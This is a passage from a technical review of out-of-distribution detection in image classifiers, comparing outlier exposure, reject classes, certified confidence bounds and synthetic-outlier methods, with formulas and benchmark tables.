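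The larger problem was that OE lowered accuracy by over 10% under covariate shift. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell. The gradient of the outlier loss suggests how this can happen. When an outlier has features that the network associates with trucks, the loss lowers the truck logit for those features to reduce the network's confidence. A blurred truck may show only some of the usual truck features, and if training has weakened their effect on the truck logit, another class can have the highest logit.

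The size of the loss may depend on the choice of outliers. STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs, and TIN-597 also comes from ImageNet. The network may have learned in part to treat images that look like ImageNet photographs as outliers, much as a text model can learn to look for capital letters. This cannot explain a loss on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which do not come from ImageNet. Fine-tuning for a few passes, as Hendrycks's team did, might also do less damage than training with outliers for 100 passes, but their experiments did not measure accuracy under covariate shift.

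Li and colleagues conclude more broadly that developers have to decide whether a system should recognise shifted inputs or flag them, because training for uncertainty on unfamiliar images hinders recognition. They also object that a network trained with OE can still only assign inputs to known classes, so its uncertainty is about which known class is right and only indirectly about whether any of them is.

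Some methods, such as SCONE (2023), try to train a network both to keep classifying known classes in new conditions and to reject new kinds of object. SCONE uses unlabelled data gathered where the system is deployed, which contains both of these as well as ordinary inputs. This avoids assuming that everything outside the training set is an outlier, but it requires data from the deployment, whereas OE needs only a collection that can be downloaded in advance.

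## A separate output for unknown inputs

Outlier Exposure (OE) does not give a classifier an output for "none of these". An alternative is to add a (K+1)-th class, often called a reject or background class, with auxiliary outliers as its training examples. The idea is decades old, and object detectors routinely use it because most regions of an image contain none of the objects they are trained to detect.

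The two designs can use the same outliers and differ only in the target. OE's target is 1/K for every known class, whereas the other design's target is 1 for the reject class and 0 for every known class. Suppose a ten-class network sees an outlier with some truck-like features and computes a logit of 5 for truck and 0 for each other class, which gives truck a probability of 94%. OE reaches its target only when the truck logit equals the others. But if the network has an eleventh logit for the reject class, with a value of 8, the reject class gets 95% and truck gets 4.7%, although the truck logit is still 5. Training also pushes the truck logit down, but the push is proportional to truck's probability, so it weakens as the reject logit grows. In principle, a reject class can therefore do less damage to the features that identify real trucks.

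A separate output also has a drawback. As Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, it requires the features of all unknown inputs to lie in one region of feature space. Because the last layer is linear, the region where any one class scores highest is convex. If the features of a letter and of a sofa both fall inside the reject region, so does every point on the line between them, and no known class can occupy those points.

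### What the outputs estimate

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what each kind of training would produce given unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. Let p(in|x) be the probability that an input x is an ID example and not an outlier, in the mix used for training. Let p(y|x, in) be the probability of class y if x is ID. A network with a reject class then converges to

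$$p(y|x) = p(\text{in}|x)\,p(y|x,\text{in}), \qquad p(K{+}1|x) = 1 - p(\text{in}|x)$$

For the uniform target, consider the average loss at a single point x. A share p(in|x) of the training examples there have real labels, and the rest have a label spread evenly over the K classes. If the network gives class k a probability of $q_k$, its average loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\,p(\text{in}|x)\,p(k|x,\text{in}) + \frac{1-p(\text{in}|x)}{K}\right]\log q_k$$

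This is a cross-entropy whose target is the expression in square brackets, and a cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the target. The best possible network therefore outputs the mixture

$$p(y|x) = p(\text{in}|x)\,p(y|x,\text{in}) + \frac{1-p(\text{in}|x)}{K}$$

If K = 10, p(in|x) = 0.2, and the leading class has probability 0.9 given that the input is ID, the mixture gives that class 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8/10 = 0.26. A network with a reject class would give the leading class 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the reject class 0.8.

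Both networks learn from the same information, but the mixture compresses it into one number. A familiar but ambiguous image, with p(in|x) = 1 and two equally likely classes, gets a confidence of 0.5. An image with p(in|x) = 0.5 and a class confidence of 0.9 also gets 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. A detector based on confidence can't tell these two apart, but a separate reject class can distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity, because its probability would be 0 for the first image and 0.5 for the second.

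A binary discriminator estimates p(in|x) more directly. It is a single output, trained with its own loss to separate ID examples from outliers, and it does not compete with the classes in the softmax. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained it jointly with a classifier, with the two sharing every layer but the last. Because the discriminator needs no class labels, it can also learn from unlabelled ID images, and the joint network did better than OE when only 10% of the ID images had labels. Energy fine-tuning, which trains on the overall level of the logits, also ranks inputs by p(in|x), at least in the ideal case.

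If the outliers encountered in use came from the same source as those in training, p(in|x) would be the best possible score. Otherwise, multiplying p(in|x) by the classifier's confidence, which depends less on the choice of outliers, may help. For a network with a reject class, that product is the largest known-class probability. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared these scores using OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as the outliers. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs.

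| Training and score | CIFAR-10: mean FPR95 | CIFAR-10: FPR95 on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100: mean FPR95 | CIFAR-100: FPR95 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, confidence | 53.0% | 60.4% | 67.6% | 80.6% |
| OE, confidence | 15.2% | 54.1% | 35.0% | 84.6% |
| Reject class, its own probability | 18.8% | 72.0% | 31.1% | 93.9% |
| Reject class, largest known-class probability | 16.5% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 84.5% |
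| Discriminator alone | 19.6% | 77.5% | 31.9% | 95.3% |
| Discriminator times class confidence | 16.0% | 58.8% | 33.0% | 82.7% |

The means are close, and no method was best across all five combinations of datasets. The pattern is clearer in the near-OOD columns, where the reject class's own probability did worse than the confidence of an ordinary network never trained on outliers. Yet in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the same score accepted only 0.05% of held-out OpenImages photographs and 2.4% of house numbers. The network had probably learned what distinguishes OpenImages from CIFAR pictures in general, and by that standard CIFAR-100 images resemble the training data. Multiplying the score by class confidence recovers most of the loss, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the combined score as the safest choice when the OOD inputs are unknown.

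### Feature length as a signal

Dhamija and colleagues took a different route. They noticed that unknown inputs tend to produce shorter feature vectors in the last hidden layer, and they designed a loss to exaggerate the difference. It starts from what they call the *entropic open-set loss*, which is the uniform-target loss that OE also uses. The *Objectosphere loss* adds a term for the length of the feature vector F(x):

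$$J = J_{\text{entropic}} + \lambda \begin{cases}\max(\xi - \lVert F(x)\rVert,\,0)^2 & \text{for a known class}\\ \lVert F(x)\rVert^2 & \text{for an outlier}\end{cases}$$

The term penalises known examples whose features are shorter than a chosen length ξ, and penalises outliers for any length above zero. If the last layer has no biases, a feature vector of zero makes every logit zero and every class equally likely. The entropic loss alone is at its minimum there, but it has other minima, because a long vector at right angles to every class's weights also gives equal logits. A small change to such a vector could quickly raise confidence. Dhamija and colleagues prove that, with the added term, zero is the only minimum for an outlier. The proof covers outliers used in training, and experiments are needed to test whether other unknown inputs also produce short vectors.

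In a digit classifier with handwritten letters as outliers, ordinary training gave an average feature length of 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for Devanagari characters, which were not in training. The entropic loss gave 50.1 and 1.5, and Objectosphere gave 76.8 and 2.2. Most of the relative separation therefore came from the uniform target, and the length term mainly widened the absolute gap.

The main test measured the share of known images that a network both accepted and classified correctly at the threshold where it accepted 1% of unknown inputs. For CIFAR-10, half of CIFAR-100's broad categories served as outliers and the other half as test data.

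| Training | Digits vs Devanagari | CIFAR-10 vs unseen CIFAR-100 categories | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.8% | 23.4% | 46.0% |
| Reject class | 75.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| Entropic | 95.8% | 35.0% | 42.8% |
| Objectosphere | 96.6% | 36.0% | 50.7% |
| Objectosphere, confidence times feature length | not reported | 43.3% | 54.5% |

On house numbers, the entropic loss did worse than ordinary training. Objectosphere did better, and its largest gains came from multiplying confidence by feature length, which in effect uses the length as a separate output. Ordinary networks also produce shorter features for unknown inputs, so some of that gain might be available without the new loss. The method also adds two settings, λ and ξ, which Dhamija and colleagues suggest tuning by training on some of the outlier classes and testing on the others.

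### Proving a bound on confidence

Uniform-target training leads to the mixture only in an ideal limit. A network can instead compute the mixture explicitly, with one component estimating p(in|x) and another estimating p(y|x, in). The network's confidence is then low wherever the estimate of p(in|x) is low, even if the classifier is confident. It is therefore possible to prove limits on the whole system's confidence by controlling only the component that estimates p(in|x), which can be much simpler than the classifier. The mixture adds the same amount to every class, so the leading class stays the same.

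Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, built the first such system, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU). It estimates how densely ID examples and outliers occur around x, using for each a sum of 100 Gaussian bell curves placed in the space of images. The ratio of the two densities gives p(in|x). With λ as the assumed ratio of outliers to ID examples, the confidence is at most

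$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{K-1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\hat p(x|\text{in})}{\hat p(x|\text{out})}\right)$$

The proof requires every outlier curve to be wider than every ID curve, a condition Meinke and Hein enforce at every training step. A Gaussian of width σ falls off as $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$ with distance d. If two curves have the same height and centre but widths of 1 and 2, the ratio of the narrower to the wider at a distance of 6 is $e^{-18}/e^{-4.5}$, or about one in 700,000. Far from the data this ratio tends to zero, so confidence tends to 1/K. For any chosen ε, the theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which no class can exceed (1 + ε)/K. It holds for any classifier, including an ordinary ReLU network of the kind that Hein and colleagues proved overconfident.

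The same formula limits confidence over a whole ball of inputs if the mixture uses the highest ID density and the lowest outlier density that any point in the ball could have. For each dataset, Meinke and Hein took 200 images of random noise and computed the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence could not exceed 1.1/K, or 11% for ten classes. They then searched those balls for images that raised confidence. On all five datasets, every search against OE found an image with higher confidence than the median real test image, and no search against CCU did. The test favoured CCU because its own guarantee determined the size of the balls.

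The guarantee added little on ordinary OOD images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 94.2% with CCU and 95.3% with OE. Sums of Gaussians are too crude to model the differences between kinds of photographs, so the bound is useful mainly for noise and for inputs far outside the normal range.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, replaced the densities with a small neural network, a binary discriminator. Their method, ProoD, aims at attackers who make tiny changes to an OOD image to raise confidence. The class confidence can never exceed 1, so for every image x′ within a distance ε of x,

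$$p(y|x') \le \frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{x'} p(\text{in}|x') + \frac{1}{K}$$

If the discriminator's output stays at or below 0.2 throughout that neighbourhood, a ten-class system's confidence cannot exceed 0.28. ProoD computes an upper bound on the discriminator's output using interval bounds, which track layer by layer the range of values that any permitted change to the input could produce. Meinke and colleagues trained the discriminator with these bounds, froze it, and trained the classifier with OE's loss on the combined output.

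ProoD also guarantees low confidence far from the training data. The discriminator's last hidden layer consists of ReLU units, whose values are never negative, and training keeps all the weights from that layer to the output negative. If at least one of those units keeps growing as an input is scaled up, the output falls without limit, so p(in|x) tends to zero and confidence tends to 1/K. The proof assumes this growth, which occurred in every case that Meinke and colleagues checked.

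One test of ProoD used nine types of animal from ImageNet and allowed attacks to change each colour value by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. With flowers as the OOD images, ProoD and OE both had an AUROC of 96.9% before any attack. An attack cut OE's to 0.2%, while ProoD's provably stays at 57.5% or above. Accuracy was 97.3% for ProoD and 97.1% for OE. The discriminator alone had an AUROC of 81.5% on unaltered flowers, so detection on unaltered images still depends mostly on the classifier, with the discriminator as a backup.

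The guarantee was much weaker on harder tasks. For a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the guaranteed AUROC was 17.3%. An attack lowered the AUROC to 17.4%, so the guarantee was almost exact. ProoD limits how far an attacker can raise the confidence, but it cannot guarantee that the discriminator was right about the original image. If the discriminator mistakes a new kind of object for a familiar one, p(in|x) is close to 1, and so is the bound on the confidence.

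### An extra logit that outgrows the others

The ReLU theorem still applies to a network with a plain reject class, because the fastest-growing of the K+1 logits is the largest far from the data. Sometimes that is the reject class's logit, but the design does not guarantee it.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, changed the formula for the extra logit. In their method, PreLoad, the known classes keep their usual logits, computed from the last hidden layer's features G(x), while the extra logit uses the squares of those features:

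$$z_{K+1}(x) = w^{\top}G(x)^2 + b, \qquad \text{every component of } w \text{ positive}$$

For example, a network with a single feature h might have a logit of 5h for a known class and 0.1h² − 3 for the reject class. At h = 10 the logits are 50 and 7, so the network predicts the known class, but at h = 100 they are 500 and 997, so it predicts the reject class. With positive weights on the squared features, the reject logit eventually exceeds any linear logit as the features grow in magnitude.

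Rashid and colleagues prove that no known class's probability can tend to 1 as an input is scaled up. For ReLU networks, they also prove a stronger result: the reject class eventually becomes the most probable one for almost every input, provided the network meets a mild condition that keeps its features growing with the input. Unlike CCU's theorem, this result doesn't specify the distance at which the change happens, and it gives no guarantee for images with ordinary pixel values.

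The far-away test inputs were random noise multiplied by 10,000. PreLoad's FPR95 was 0% on all five training datasets, while OE's was 56.6% on MNIST and above 99% on the other four. The plain reject class averaged 0% on MNIST, 20% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on SVHN over five runs. The error bars match what we would see if it had failed completely in one of the five runs on CIFAR-10 and four of the five on SVHN. Whether the extra logit was the steepest therefore seems to have depended on chance.

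On realistic images, the plain reject class did just as well. The results below are averages over six OOD datasets, with 300,000 web images from the tiny-images collection as outliers.

| Training | CIFAR-10: mean FPR95 | CIFAR-100: mean FPR95 | CIFAR-100: FPR95 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.1% | 77.2% | 79.2% |
| OE | 11.7% | 60.2% | 80.7% |
| Plain reject class | 5.7% | 27.5% | 79.4% |
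| PreLoad | 6.0% | 25.9% | 80.5% |

The squared features thus correct the network's behaviour on inputs far from the training data with no visible drawback, but the improvement on realistic data comes from the reject class and the outliers used to train it. No method helped the CIFAR-100 network reject CIFAR-10 images, and a fine-tuned version of PreLoad did worse there, at 88.9%.

A reject class can also interfere with recognizing familiar objects in poor conditions, because a corrupted image may resemble the outliers. Rashid and colleagues measured the gap between confidence and accuracy as they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more and more severely. The gap grew most for ordinary training, and next most for the plain reject class and energy fine-tuning. It stayed smallest with OE, followed by the fine-tuned versions of PreLoad and of an OE variant. OE therefore coped better with corruption on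 this measure, although the truck example suggested that a reject class might preserve more of what identifies a known class.

### How much depends on the outliers

The same design can give very different results with different outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a reject class with OpenImages as outliers, and their network accepted 72.0% of CIFAR-100 images as CIFAR-10. Rashid and colleagues used the tiny images, and theirs accepted 26.5%. OE's figure also fell, but by less, from 54.1% to 33.4%. The two teams used different networks and training settings, so the outliers may not explain the whole difference. But CIFAR's own pictures come from the tiny-images collection, so a network can't use an easy cue to tell those outliers apart from CIFAR and has to learn more about the objects. Dhamija and colleagues found a similar effect with digits. Training a digit classifier with letters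 as outliers helped it reject CIFAR photographs, but training it with CIFAR photographs did not help it reject letters.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small experiment. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "unknown" class, and tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which have fur like porcupines. The loss would lead one to expect this. Fur is enough to tell a porcupine from a keyboard, a cup or a skyscraper, so the network can minimise the loss without learning any finer features.

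Li and colleagues measured how closely the test classes resembled the training ones by comparing language-model representations of words. These are only a rough guide to what pictures look like. For example, "mouse" may be close to "keyboard" because of the computer device, even when the pictures show the animal. The experiment also used only two outlier classes, far fewer than anyone would use in practice. It shows how a reject class fails, but not how often one trained on a broad collection would fail. Li and colleagues think the outlier examples must represent the OOD inputs that will turn up later, and that this is often unrealistic, as in driving, where each surprise is different.

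*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) at first looks like evidence against using a separate output for unknown inputs. The study trained networks to sort photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and "healthy", using 1,600 outliers from ImageNet-O, a set of pictures chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers. The test sets of cars, textures and flowers were separate from those outliers.

| Training | Accuracy (averaged over classes) | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
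|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate yes/no output per disease, no outliers | 94.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| OE | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Reject class | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Shah treats the reject class as an approximate upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking, arguing that it needs labelled OOD data from the start. That seems too harsh, since OE used the same 1,600 images and also needs them labelled as outliers. The comparison is unequal for other reasons. The reject-class network was trained from ImageNet weights with a separate yes/no output for each class, while OE fine-tuned the finished softmax classifier at a low learning rate. Without any outliers, separate outputs alone raised AUROC on flowers from the ordinary network's 41.5% to 79.4%, so part of the reject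 class's lead may come from them. The 41.5% is uncertain, because it comes from Shah's table of results and the text gives 58%. Shah also tried only a few settings for each method.

Even so, the reject class succeeded, with a near-perfect score on three unseen datasets, and the task helps to explain why. Photographs of apple leaves look much alike, so 1,600 varied pictures may be enough to teach a network pretrained on ImageNet that anything without an apple leaf is unknown. Shah did not test the equivalent of the hamster, which would be a leaf from another crop or an apple leaf with a disease missing from the training set.

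## Training on manufactured outliers

Outlier Exposure (OE) and reject classes both need a collection of outliers, and their results depend heavily on the collection chosen. For specialised data, a good one may be expensive or may not exist. Several groups have therefore tried to manufacture outliers, either from random noise or from the training data. Some methods alter pixels, some train a second network to generate images, and the most recent ones create points in the classifier's feature space.

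### Noise images and the worst case near them

After proving that ReLU networks become overconfident far from their training data, Hein and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by training on noise. Half of their noise images are training images with the pixels shuffled, and the other half have random pixel values. Blurring gives both kinds smooth patches, and rescaling then restores the contrast. Their first method, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), uses one noise image z for every training image and minimises

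$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_k \log p_k(z)\right]$$

The second term is lowest when every class has probability 1/K, as in OE, but the gradients differ. CEDA's gradient on the leading logit is $1 - p_{\max}$, whereas OE's is $p_{\max} - 1/K$. For a ten-class network that is 99.9% confident, the gradients are 0.001 and 0.899, so CEDA's correction is weakest where the network is most overconfident. Nevertheless, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) report in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* that the two losses usually differ little in practice.

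A network can be unsure about every noise image in training and still be confident about an image very close to one of them. The second method, ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), therefore trains on the worst image it can find near each noise image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_{\lVert u-z\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_k \log p_k(u)\right]$$

The inner maximisation adjusts the image's pixels while the network's weights stay fixed. Starting from z, the algorithm computes how each pixel affects the network's confidence and moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises it. No pixel may end up more than ε = 0.3 from its starting value, on a scale from 0 to 1. After 40 steps, training adjusts the weights to lower the network's confidence on the resulting image.

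These are the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The adversarial noise comes from a search of 200 steps, five times as long as in training.

| Test images | Mean confidence: ordinary | CEDA | ACET | AUROC: ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
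| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 85.8% |

CEDA corrected the network's overconfidence on noise but not on images close to noise, while ACET corrected both. Neither reduced classification accuracy. Both helped the network detect house numbers as outliers, although it never trained on any. They made almost no difference on photographs, and the AUROC fell slightly for classrooms.

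Training on noise helped more when the task was simpler. For a network trained on house numbers, ACET raised the AUROC on the same classroom photographs from 94.5% to 99.7% and lowered mean confidence on them from 72% to 15%. Perhaps a digit classifier relies on a few kinds of stroke that photographs and noise both lack, whereas a photograph classifier relies on textures and shapes that also appear in unfamiliar photographs.

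ACET delays the effect described by the ReLU theorem but does not remove it. Hein and colleagues scaled up noise inputs until the network was 99.9% confident about them. The median scaling factor required rose from 8.1 with ordinary training to 45.3 with ACET on CIFAR-10, and from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

The results were better on scaled images projected back into the valid pixel range. The share of these images on which the network was more than 95% confident fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and from 99.8% to zero for CIFAR-100. So the CIFAR-100 network improved on valid images but hardly changed far outside the valid range. The house-number network was still overconfident on half of the projected images.

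### Guaranteed low confidence around an outlier

ACET's search can miss the worst image in the neighbourhood. GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), by Bitterwolf and colleagues, replaces the search with a calculation that covers every image there. It starts from real outliers, the same tiny images that OE used, and manufactures only the variations around them.

The calculation uses interval bounds. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b + 1, where a can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its largest possible value is 2(0.6) − 3(0.1) + 1 = 1.9 and its smallest is 2(0.4) − 3(0.3) + 1 = 0.9. Repeating this layer by layer turns a range for each pixel into a range for each feature. At the last layer, the algorithm computes an upper bound $d_{kl}$ on the difference between every pair of logits $f_k - f_l$. For every image x′ in the neighbourhood,

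$$\max_k p_k(x') \le \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l} e^{-d_{kl}}}$$

GOOD guaranteed that a CIFAR-10 network's confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee would not exceed 22.7%, even if an attacker changed each colour value by up to 0.01. This bound follows because none of the network's ten logits could exceed another by more than 0.97 under such an attack. An OE network also had low confidence on the original photograph, but an attack within the same limits made it overconfident.

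Interval bounds are often loose, because they treat the inputs to each layer as if they varied independently. If two units both equal a, their difference is always zero, but the calculation allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. This slack builds up over many layers, so GOOD has to train the network to make the bounds small. Its loss on an outlier is

$$\log\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{k,l} d_{kl}^{\,2}\right)$$

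The logarithm is there because the bounds can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss. Even so, training can fail completely unless the size of the neighbourhood and the weight of this loss increase gradually.

Requiring a guarantee for every outlier makes ordinary detection worse on CIFAR-10. The tiny images still include pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes, and training the network to be unsure about them also lowers its confidence on many CIFAR-10 test images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore rank the outliers in each batch and apply the neighbourhood loss only to the easiest, for example the first 80%. For the rest, the loss covers only the image itself.

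With this method, a digit classifier trained without any letters matched the best detectors of its time at telling letters from digits. GOOD barely reduced accuracy on the original tasks, but it could handle only smaller neighbourhoods as the tasks got harder, with sizes falling from 0.3 for digits to 0.03 for house numbers and 0.01 for CIFAR-10.

### Noise around the training data

A regression network predicts a number, so on an unfamiliar input it should give a wide range of plausible values. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, train for this by adding random noise to each training input x to get an altered input x̃. They then minimise

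$$-\ln p_{\text{model}}(y|x) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\left[\mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_y^2)\,\Vert\, p_{\text{model}}(\cdot|\tilde{x})\right]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The target for the altered input is a wide bell curve centred on the original label $y$. Suppose its standard deviation $\sigma_y$ is 1 and the model's prediction is also centred on $y$. The penalty is 47.2 if the model's standard deviation is 0.1, but only 1.8 if it is 10, so the loss penalizes overconfidence much more than excessive caution.

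Some altered inputs will fall among the training data, where a wide prediction would be wrong. In the main version of the method, the wide target therefore applies only to epistemic uncertainty about the *average* outcome. The network has a probability distribution over its last-layer weights, so its estimate of the average has a spread. A separate output learns the aleatoric noise in the data. Another version adds an output that estimates whether an input is OOD, and uses that estimate to mix the usual prediction with a wide one.

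Hafner and colleagues hypothesized that teaching a network to be uncertain near the edge of its training data would also make it uncertain about everything beyond. They tested this on a noisy sine curve. The networks could train only on data from two bands of the curve, starting with ten points and repeatedly choosing another to label. Networks trained with noise contrastive priors made smaller errors outside those bands than a standard Bayesian network, which stayed overconfident there. The researchers also report a significant improvement over published results in predicting delays on a dataset of 700,000 flights with eight variables each.

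With a single input variable, noise can only move a point left or right, so the point soon reaches the edge of the data. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, and changing them at random mostly produces speckle, which a network can recognise without learning anything about unfamiliar objects. This happened when Hendrycks and colleagues tried noisy training images as outliers.

### Images from a generator

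Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, also wanted outliers close to the training data, but with the structure of real images. They argued for nearby outliers with a two-dimensional example, in which the known classes were two clusters of points near the centre of a square 100 units wide. A classifier trained with 100 outliers scattered over the whole square was still overconfident next to the clusters. When the 100 outliers came from an inner square 40 units wide, the classifier was confident on the clusters and unsure everywhere else in the large square.

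The inner square has 16% of the area, so its outliers were about six times as dense. Lee and colleagues expect that enough outliers from the whole square would work as well. The demonstration therefore shows that fewer outliers are needed when they are close to the training data. This matters more for images, because no feasible number of outliers could fill the space of possible images. The demonstration does not show that the network stays uncertain arbitrarily far from the training data, and a theorem by Hein and colleagues rules this out for ReLU networks in almost every direction.

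To make nearby outliers, they used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator G turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. In an ordinary GAN, this competition teaches the generator to imitate the training data. Lee and colleagues train the GAN and the classifier together on

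$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[-\log p_\theta(y|x)]}_{\text{classify real images}} + \beta\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{G}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\Vert p_\theta(\cdot|x))\right]}_{\text{be unsure about generated ones}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{G}[\log(1-D(x))]}_{\text{ordinary GAN loss}}$$

where θ stands for the classifier's weights. The middle term is the loss that OE later adopted, apart from a constant. Each round of training updates the discriminator, then the generator, then the classifier. The GAN loss draws generated images towards the training data, while the middle term draws them towards places where the classifier is unsure. The generator should therefore settle at the edge of the data, and in two dimensions it did.

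A weakness of this design is that the generator and the classifier both lower the middle term, so the generator tends to produce images about which the classifier is already unsure. The classifier has little left to learn from these. ACET's search, by contrast, looks for images on which the classifier is wrongly confident. Training depends on the discriminator to keep drawing the generator's images towards the known classes, but if it draws them too close, the classifier learns to be unsure about familiar images. When Lee and colleagues tried their generator on handwritten digits, some of its images still looked like digits.

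At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, joint training raised the share of LSUN scenes that a CIFAR-10 classifier rejected from 14.0% to 39.1%. For a house-number classifier, the share rose from 46.3% to 98.9%. Before joint training, the CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of only 80%, and its AUROC on the LSUN scenes was 40.7%, which is worse than chance. Lee and colleagues also tuned the settings on 1,000 images from each OOD test dataset, an advantage that a deployed system would not have.

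The GAN could beat real outliers when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, but the real outliers were a narrow set, all of them house numbers. A classifier trained with them rejected 99.8% of other house numbers but only 10.5% of LSUN scenes, fewer than with ordinary training. A classifier with a reject class trained on the same house numbers rejected none of the scenes. When the classifier was trained on house numbers and the real outliers were CIFAR-10 photographs, real outliers worked slightly better than the GAN, and the classifier rejected 100% of the scenes.

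Hendrycks and colleagues ran a fairer test of the GAN. They used Lee's published code with its default settings and tested a single network on all the OOD datasets. They then fine-tuned that network with varied real outliers from the tiny images. The false-alarm rates are FPR95 with OOD images as positives.

| Training | CIFAR-10: false alarms | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-100: false alarms | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
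|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.3% | 88.1% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| With GAN images | 37.3% | 89.6% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| With GAN images, then real outliers | 11.8% | 97.2% | 49.0% | 77.9% |

The GAN raised AUROC a little on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it made false alarms more common at the strict threshold. Real outliers improved both measures much more. The default settings may not have suited the GAN, but a method that needs separate tuning for each kind of OOD input would be hard to use. Hendrycks and colleagues could not extend the test to larger images or text because GANs of this type could not generate them reliably.

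### Outliers inside the network

A generator has to produce every pixel of an image, but the classifier reduces that image to a few hundred features before assigning a class. Later methods generate those features directly.

VOS (virtual outlier synthesis, 2022) fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, draws many random samples from it and keeps the least likely ones as outliers. In high dimensions, even rare samples lie only a little further out than ordinary ones. With 128 independent features, a typical sample is about 11.3 standard deviations from the class centre, while a 1-in-10,000 sample is about 14 away. If real features don't follow the Gaussian closely, such a point can easily fall inside a known class. NPOS (non-parametric outlier synthesis, 2023) makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It creates outliers by adding Gaussian noise to training features that lie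 far from their neighbours, and so near the edge of the data.

Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that both methods stay too close to their starting points. In their plots, some VOS outliers fall inside known classes and NPOS outliers bunch together. Their own method, HamOS, takes a longer walk through the space between classes:

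1. It scales all features to length 1 and starts at the midpoint between the centres of two neighbouring classes.
2. It scores any position by its distance to the k-th nearest training feature of each of the two classes, averaged over both. A higher score means the position is less like either class.
3. It gives the point a random push and simulates its motion as if it were a ball rolling on a surface that slopes down towards higher scores. This technique, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, can cover a long distance in one move.
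4. It rejects the new position if training features are much denser there than at the midpoint. Otherwise it saves the position as an outlier and repeats from there.

HamOS trains on these outliers and also uses a contrastive loss, which pulls features of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. CIDER, which appears in the comparison below, uses the same loss without outliers. ID images are the positives for FPR95 here.

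| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence | 32.2% | 59.8% | — | — |
| Ordinary training, nearest-neighbour distance | 22.9% | 57.0% | — | — |
| CIDER (no outliers) | 16.3% | 49.6% | 46.3% | 73.1% |
| VOS | 42.4% | 58.6% | 46.0% | 76.3% |
| NPOS | 14.4% | 51.4% | 50.4% | 69.9% |
| HamOS | 10.5% | 46.7% | 44.6% | 76.1% |

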